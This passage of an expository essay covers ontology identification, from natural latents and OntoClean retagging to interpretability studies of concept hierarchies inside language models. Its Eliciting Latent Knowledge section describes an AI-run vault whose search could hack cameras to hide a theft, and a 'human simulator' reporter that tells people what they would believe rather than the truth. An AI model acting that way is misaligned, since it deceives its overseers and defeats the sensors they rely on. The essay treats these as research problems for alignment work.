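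The method can also reverse a goal when the agent can't observe what it cares about. For example, a sealed box might hold either a diamond or a piece of glass, with no action or sensor that could reveal which. Both models have one state for each. Matching diamond with diamond gives an error of zero, but so does matching diamond with glass, because the two states behave identically and the method doesn't use their names. If the agent uses the second match, it will prefer the glass.

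Finally, φ has to translate *every* new state into old ones, even a state that resembles none of them. It would probably translate carbon-14 as carbon, since the two behave almost identically, and few people would mind. If it translated chimpanzees in the same way, their value would depend on how well the old model's predictions about people fitted chimpanzees' behaviour, which isn't what people mean when they ask how much a chimpanzee matters.

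AIXI-atomic couldn't use the method, because it never adopts a new model. De Blanc suggests giving an agent many possible models and translating the goal into each before switching the agent on. The programmers would then have to include nuclear physics, or something close to it, among those models before anyone had discovered it.

### When a translation must exist

De Blanc's method finds the closest map even if every map is poor. Wentworth and Lorell ask in *Natural Latents* (2025) when one model's concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with hidden variables, and Bob's may be completely different from Alice's.

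Alice's variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, learning X₁ gives you no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated portions of it. You can measure the temperature in either portion, and once you know it, the detailed motion in one gives you almost no further information about the other.

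Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is a natural latent, any hidden variables Bob uses will determine it, provided they also satisfy mediation. Mediation means that Bob's variables capture everything X₁ and X₂ share, and redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ share Λ. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse for any Λ that satisfies mediation. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ alone as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure that his variables determine Λ only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it by themselves.

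If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

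*Condensation* explains Sam Eisenstat's related theory of whole systems of concepts. It compares a mind to an information desk where clerks fetch every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions and try to carry as little text as possible. If visitors ask about both fluids and populations, a separate notebook on differential equations saves effort because the notebooks on those two subjects don't have to repeat the material. Eisenstat proves that any two nearly optimal ways of organising the notebooks contain roughly equivalent concepts.

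These theorems are encouraging for diamonds. If two chips come from the same stone, a test of either can show that the stone is diamond, so any model that fully explains what the chips have in common must determine this too. But a sensitive enough test of either could also show what share of its carbon is carbon-14. The same model must therefore determine both "diamond" and "diamond without carbon-14", and the theorem doesn't establish which one the old goal referred to or provide a way to find either concept in the model. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

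### Retagging carbon

Formal ontology might help by showing how a concept has changed. Nobody seems to have applied OntoClean to the diamond maximizer, so the following analysis is original. It compares the tags Carbon gets in the old model with those it gets in the new one.

In a world of indivisible, unchanging atoms, a carbon atom must remain carbon for as long as it exists, so the class of carbon atoms is rigid (+R). In nuclear physics, a neutron in a carbon-14 nucleus can turn into a proton, which makes the atom nitrogen. Carbon-12 doesn't decay, but in a star it can absorb a proton and become nitrogen too. If the atom survives these changes, no carbon atom has to remain carbon, and the class is anti-rigid (~R).

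Whether the atom survives depends on what makes it the same atom, and the physics can be described either way. These are the tags for two possible new meanings of "carbon":

| What destroys an atom | Six protons, any number of neutrons | Six protons and six neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in its protons or neutrons | +R | +R |
| Only a change in its number of protons | +R | ~R |
| Neither | ~R | ~R |

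In the first and last rows, the two meanings have the same tag, so rigidity can't help choose between them. In the middle row the tags differ, and a machine that tried to preserve the old +R tag would choose "any number of neutrons" and count carbon-14 as carbon. But an analyst who uses that row has already decided that protons matter to what an atom is and neutrons don't, which is almost the same as deciding that carbon-14 is carbon.

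Requiring a rigid class would be a mistake in the last row. For an atom that starts as carbon and ends as nitrogen, the rigid class, corresponding to Guarino and Welty's Lepidopteran, would be something like Atom. If a machine replaced carbon with Atom in its goal, the goal would no longer distinguish carbon from nitrogen.

The unity tag may also change. An indivisible atom is trivially a whole. In the new model, neighbouring atoms in a diamond share electrons, and if a shared electron is part of both atoms, the atoms partly overlap. By Kaplan's proof, a class whose instances partly overlap can't have a unity criterion, so Carbon would lose its +U tag. The machine would then need a rule for where one atom ends and the next begins.

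OntoClean's usual constraints wouldn't detect either change. Carbon can stay under Atom when it becomes anti-rigid, just as Student can stay under Person. Someone can detect the changes only by comparing the old tags with the new ones, so the old tags and the reasons for them have to be kept. A changed tag could then prompt the programmers to ask, for example, whether the machine should replace atoms that turn into nitrogen.

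Written definitions would help them answer. Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies*, find that anchoring a formal ontology in natural language reduces uncertainty about what its terms refer to, but doesn't remove it. A note that carbon is "the element in coal and pencil lead" would rule out nitrogen, but if the programmers wrote it before anyone knew about isotopes, it wouldn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

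Retagging wouldn't alert the programmers to the question about chimpanzees. If "person" came to mean a being with certain mental abilities, the tag might change, because an injury can take those abilities away. That change would alert the programmers to people with brain damage, but the tag records whether a member of the class could stop belonging to it, not whether chimpanzees belong to it.

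## A diamond in a vault: finding concepts inside a trained network

The diamond maximizer's programmers had to find diamonds in a world model that they hadn't written. Engineers who train a neural network face a similar task, because training produces a huge set of unlabelled numbers instead of a list of classes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem using a diamond in a vault.

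### The vault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system chooses the actions. One network, the predictor, takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A second network learns from people which predicted videos look good, and a search program picks the actions whose predicted video this network rates highest.

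That video may hide a theft. A thief could swap the diamond for a fake, or hack the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond. More cameras would help, but a powerful search could find actions that defeat those too.

The predictor must take the hacking into account to predict what the hacked camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable answers only for easy cases, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and everyone can follow what it does. The difficulty is getting the reporter to answer correctly in harder cases too.

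### Translating or imitating

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and people both reason with variables linked by cause and effect. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. People might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

A *direct translator* looks for the diamond among the predictor's points and converts the result into the human variable. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

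| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works. | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view. | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes it without a visible trace. | No | Yes |

Training covers only cases like the first two, so both reporters score perfectly. If a person mislabels a video, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

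Christiano and colleagues look for penalties that would make training favour the translator, but they find a way each one could fail:

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. | If the predictor works with atoms or fields, translation may be more complex than imitation. |
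| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work. | Imitating a person may be quick on the training questions. |
| Waiting for the predictor's final results | The simulator needs the finished video. | If a thief will steal only when undetectable, "people will think it's safe" is settled before the theft. |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits only one predictor. | A simulator can recognise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. |

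They think a penalty on computing time might still work if the training questions are hard enough.

A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds with identical camera images, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by reacting to an irrelevant hidden difference, such as the temperature of a wire. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes another approach that looks for cases where the predictor arrives at an image of the diamond in an unusual way.

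Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" to mean matching the predictor's variables to people's, which is one part of the problem. They think a clean mismatch, such as when people think in terms of solid objects and the network represents atoms, is useful for examples but unlikely in practice. They worry more about networks whose calculations don't divide into recognisable concepts. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

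### Could an automatic method be safe?

One argument suggests that no automatic method can solve ontology identification safely from easy examples alone. Suppose a method always finds a reporter that meets two conditions. It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it answers "yes" in at least one case that people can't judge themselves. Someone could then use the method repeatedly:

1. Start with the cases that people can judge.
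2. Use the method to find a reporter that correctly answers "yes" in at least one further case.
3. Add the new cases to the examples.
4. Train a new predictor on a different task if necessary, and run the method again.

No reporter answers "yes" wrongly, so the growing collection of answers contains no false "yes". If a further case can always be found, the process can't stop until it has covered every case. But adding one new case per round might never cover them all, even if the process runs forever.

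Full coverage would include cases where people have to decide how to extend a word. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog's body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond, by contrast, changes nothing its owner would care about. To extend "healthy" and "diamond" correctly, the method would have to reflect what people want from dogs and from diamonds. But its examples contain only factual answers about easy cases, so it is unclear where the method would get that information.

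One reply is that the reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could answer "unclear" for the mirrored dog, and the search program could consider only plans that clearly leave the diamond in the vault. Another reply is that we shouldn't assume a further case can always be found. That assumption is plausible for questions with objective answers, the kind Christiano and colleagues had in mind. It is much less plausible for disputed cases, so it is unsurprising that it leads to an implausible result there.

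The reply is that a reporter must recognise which cases are unclear. Mirroring a dog would kill it, although moving it or turning it around is harmless, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't know to treat mirroring differently. This is a good objection to a promise that the reporter will *never* be wrong. It matters less for a cautious reporter that answers "unclear" whenever a case differs much from its examples, although such a reporter would also reject many good plans.

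### Why the concepts might match anyway

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners in the same world will mostly arrive at the same concepts. If so, a network that predicts the vault's cameras probably has something close to the human concept of a diamond, and a translator could be fairly simple. Wentworth and Lorell offer evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out the likely meanings. Researchers find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and engineers have successfully combined parts of different networks.

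Their theorem guarantees a match for natural latents, such as the temperature of a gas, but a useful natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if both observations fix the value of some common quantity and are otherwise independent. The theorem also requires both agents to make the same predictions, but people can't predict what the SmartVault's more complicated actions will do.

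The approximate version of the theorem leaves room for a theft. In an invented example, the vault has a camera and a scale under the diamond, and the scale is always right:

| Share of days | Where the diamond is | What the camera shows |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | In the vault | A diamond |
| 9.9% | Out on loan | An empty stand |
| 0.1% | Stolen | A diamond, because a thief has hacked the camera |

Someone who sees only the image has, on average, about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. "The diamond is there" is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and by the theorem, the network's hidden variables determine it to within about 0.02 bits. But this is also true of a network whose only hidden variable is *what the image shows*. That variable has the same value when a hacked camera hides a theft as when the diamond is safe, so a reporter that relied on it would miss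 every such theft.

Christiano and colleagues are also less confident that concepts will match. They think some of the reasoning in large language models may have no short explanation, and that the models may become harder to understand as they surpass people.

### WordNet inside Gemma

Researchers can test for shared concepts in language models by looking for a human hierarchy, such as WordNet's, inside them. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, did this for 957 WordNet concepts in Google's model Gemma. A language model turns the text so far into a vector and compares it with a vector for each word in its vocabulary. The better the two line up, the more probable the word. Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each concept and found that a child's vector is roughly its parent's plus an addition at right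 angles to it:

mammal = animal + *d*, where *d* is perpendicular to animal

For example, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). Changing "mammal" to "bird" changes the second and third numbers but leaves the first at 1, so the result is still an animal. In slides with the same title, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) show that the similarities between concept vectors in Gemma 2B reflect distances in WordNet. The final version by Park and colleagues (2025) adds tests on LLaMA-3.

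The right angles may be a poor sign of a hierarchy. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that they appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* adds theoretical arguments for why this happens.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) later gave each concept a randomly chosen wrong parent, and the pattern largely disappeared. This answers only part of the objection, because the vector for "animal" comes partly from words for mammals. A true parent and child therefore share data, while most random pairs don't. A stricter control would use invented parents that contain the child's words, such as "mammals and tools".

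Nava and Wyart also have a simpler explanation for the geometry. Words that are close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear close together in text. They measure this with

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word alone. M is zero if the words appear together only as often as chance predicts. In a small hierarchy of organisms, their fitted curve for M falls by about 71% with each extra link between two words.

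They prove that if M depends only on distance in a regular tree and falls steadily as distance grows, the main directions in the word vectors split broad branches before narrow ones. In the example, plants separate from animals first, and then birds from fish and flowers from trees. The same order appeared in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, a much simpler method based on which words occur together. Vectors calculated from their fitted curve alone also reproduced the right angles.

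Word2vec and Gemma are very different learners that arrive at similar structures, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But both learned from text, so the match is weak evidence about what a network trained on camera images would learn. Co-occurrence is also not enough to establish a subclass link. It is symmetric, so it doesn't show which word names the parent, and it doesn't show whether the link holds necessarily. "Bicycle" and "stock item" may often appear together on shops' websites, but a bicycle can stop being a stock item.

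### Reading parents from activations

Other methods try to recover which of two linked concepts is the subclass. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a direction in the model's vectors for each of a set of attributes. If one concept scores high on another's attributes, the method infers that the first is a subclass of the second. Measured against WordNet's links, the best F-measures were 77.1 out of 100 for animals, with LLaMA, and 75.6 for food, with Gemma.

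Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, worked with activations, the vectors that a model computes as it processes a text. They estimated a linear map between the activations for a child and those for its parent, and tested it on parts of the hierarchy that they hadn't used to build it. They also tried steering the model. For example, they would subtract the vector for "part of France" from the activations for "Paris", add the one for "part of Germany", and check whether the model now rated Germany as more likely. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

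| Domain | Correct parent found | Steering worked |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

Only some of these are subclass links. Cetacean is a subclass of mammal, but Osaka is *part* of Japan and Lionel Messi is an *instance* of soccer player.

Sakata and colleagues used only links that the model had identified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so each error is a mismatch between the model's answer and the method's result. In one case, the method correctly placed the dolphin under cetaceans, but then under fish instead of mammals. The model may represent dolphins as somewhat fish-like, or the linear map may have failed.

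Researchers may also find a parent in the activations even when it has little effect on the model's answers. On organism links that all four tested models had answered correctly, the method found the right parent in Qwen3 14B 80% of the time, but steering worked only 12% of the time.

### General features with holes

Many researchers look for concepts in a network using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. One feature might respond to text about Asia and another to text about India. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes each active feature.

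This penalty can make a general feature fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call feature absorption. Because India is in Asia, the autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by building the Asia part into the India feature. The general feature then responds to Asia *except* India, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that responds to Mary and Jane but not to Lily, because Lily has its own feature.

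These features would form a defective concept hierarchy, because a parent concept should apply wherever its child does. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as a failure of this condition. A parent can also be missing. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a feature for punctuation marks can split into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

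*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for the reverse case, in which a feature for fruit replaces separate ones for apples, bananas and pears. It gives a threshold for when this pays. Suppose *k* child concepts are active, each active feature costs λ, and α measures how far each child differs from the parent. A simplified tally gives the same threshold:

| Features used | Cost of features | Reconstruction error | Total |
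|---|---|---|---|
| One for the parent | λ | kα² | λ + kα² |
| One for each child | kλ | 0 | kλ |

The totals are equal when λ = α²k/(k − 1). For three fruits and α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.375. If λ is 0.5, the single fruit feature gives the lower total (1.25 against 1.5), but if λ is 0.2, separate features give the lower total (0.6 against 0.95). A researcher's choice of λ can therefore determine whether the dictionary contains a feature for apples.

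To measure absorption of a general feature, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the concept directly from the activations. They then look for cases that the probe gets right and the main feature misses, and check whether another active feature points in the same direction as the probe. In an illustration from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main feature for "starts with S" responds to seven of ten words and other features cover the remaining three, so the absorption score is 30%.

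The probe's success shows that the information is still in the network, so the gap is in the autoencoder's dictionary. An auditor who treated features as classes could wrongly report that the network does not represent India as part of Asia.

### Stated and internal hierarchies

A hierarchy a model writes can pass every check and still differ from the concepts the model computes with. This difference matters if the model itself has to follow rules about patients or medicines, because its behaviour may depend on how it groups things internally. If a separate program uses the hierarchy, as a verifier would for the hospital robot, the links only need to be true and suit the specification.

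Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, found evidence for this using a taxonomy they had invented. They made up eight things with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", arranged them in a three-level tree, and mixed sentences about their properties into ordinary training text. The sentences never mentioned the categories. After training, a clustering program recovered the whole tree from the activations of OLMo 2 1B, and nearly all of it from those of Pythia 160M.

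The models also used the tree to generalize, extending a property learned about one thing more strongly to others in the same category than to things outside it. If a hospital's model had grouped teenagers with adults in this way, it could apply a new fact about adult doses to teenagers even if its written hierarchy separated them.

Larger models extended properties along the tree less, apparently because they memorised the individual facts faster. When a prompt implied a different taxonomy, the models used that one instead. Putting an audited hierarchy in the prompt might therefore help, but the experiment used invented words, and a prompt may not override familiar categories as easily.

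An auditor could compare the two hierarchies by eliciting links from a model with public weights and then looking for the same links in its activations:

| The model states the link | The link appears in its activations | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model may use the link, though the link can still be false. |
| Yes | No | The model has learned the sentence without using the link, or the method missed it. |
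| No | Yes | The elicitation left the link out, or the method mistook related words for a subclass link. |

Several studies have made part of this comparison. *Asking without Telling* (2020) drew categories from two early language models, ELMo and BERT, and compared these categories with human ontologies, but not with anything the models stated. The models in *The LLM Bottleneck* fit the last row of the table because their answers were worse than their internal representations.

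In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tested seven text-only models and versions of them trained further on images. Most did well on questions such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" Similarity between concepts in the models' word vectors correlated only moderately with closeness in WordNet, between 0.38 and 0.43. Both results can hold, because a model can answer every such question correctly even if the distances between its concepts don't match those in WordNet.

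Qin and colleagues also asked about objects in a described scene, replacing a word such as "dog" with "animal". The image-trained versions mostly did better, although image training had hardly changed their word vectors or their answers about the links themselves. So a link can appear in both a model's answers and its vectors even when the model fails to use it.

*Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (2026) comes closer to an audit of generated links. It measures how well a model's representations pick out the correct parent from many candidates, in taxonomies written by people and in versions revised by Claude Haiku 3.5. But Haiku's activations aren't public, so the test can't compare the revised taxonomies with Haiku's own concepts. Nobody seems to have compared a full hierarchy written by a model, link by link, with the same model's activations.

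Such a comparison would need to allow for errors in the method. Sakata and colleagues' method found the right parent for 72% of links between organisms. At that accuracy, a 360-link hierarchy would produce about 100 apparent mismatches even if the stated and internal hierarchies agreed perfectly. Like the human simulator, a probe trained on WordNet's links could also learn to predict what WordNet's editors would write instead of finding the model's own concept. Steering partly guards against this because it tests whether changing the activations changes what the model does.

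The same approach could test for rigidity. A researcher could give a model a story in which a shop sells a bicycle to Ana, and check which parts of its representation of the bicycle change. If the part for "stock item" weakens and the part for "bicycle" stays, the model represents being a stock item as temporary, even if its written hierarchy contains the link "every bicycle is a stock item".
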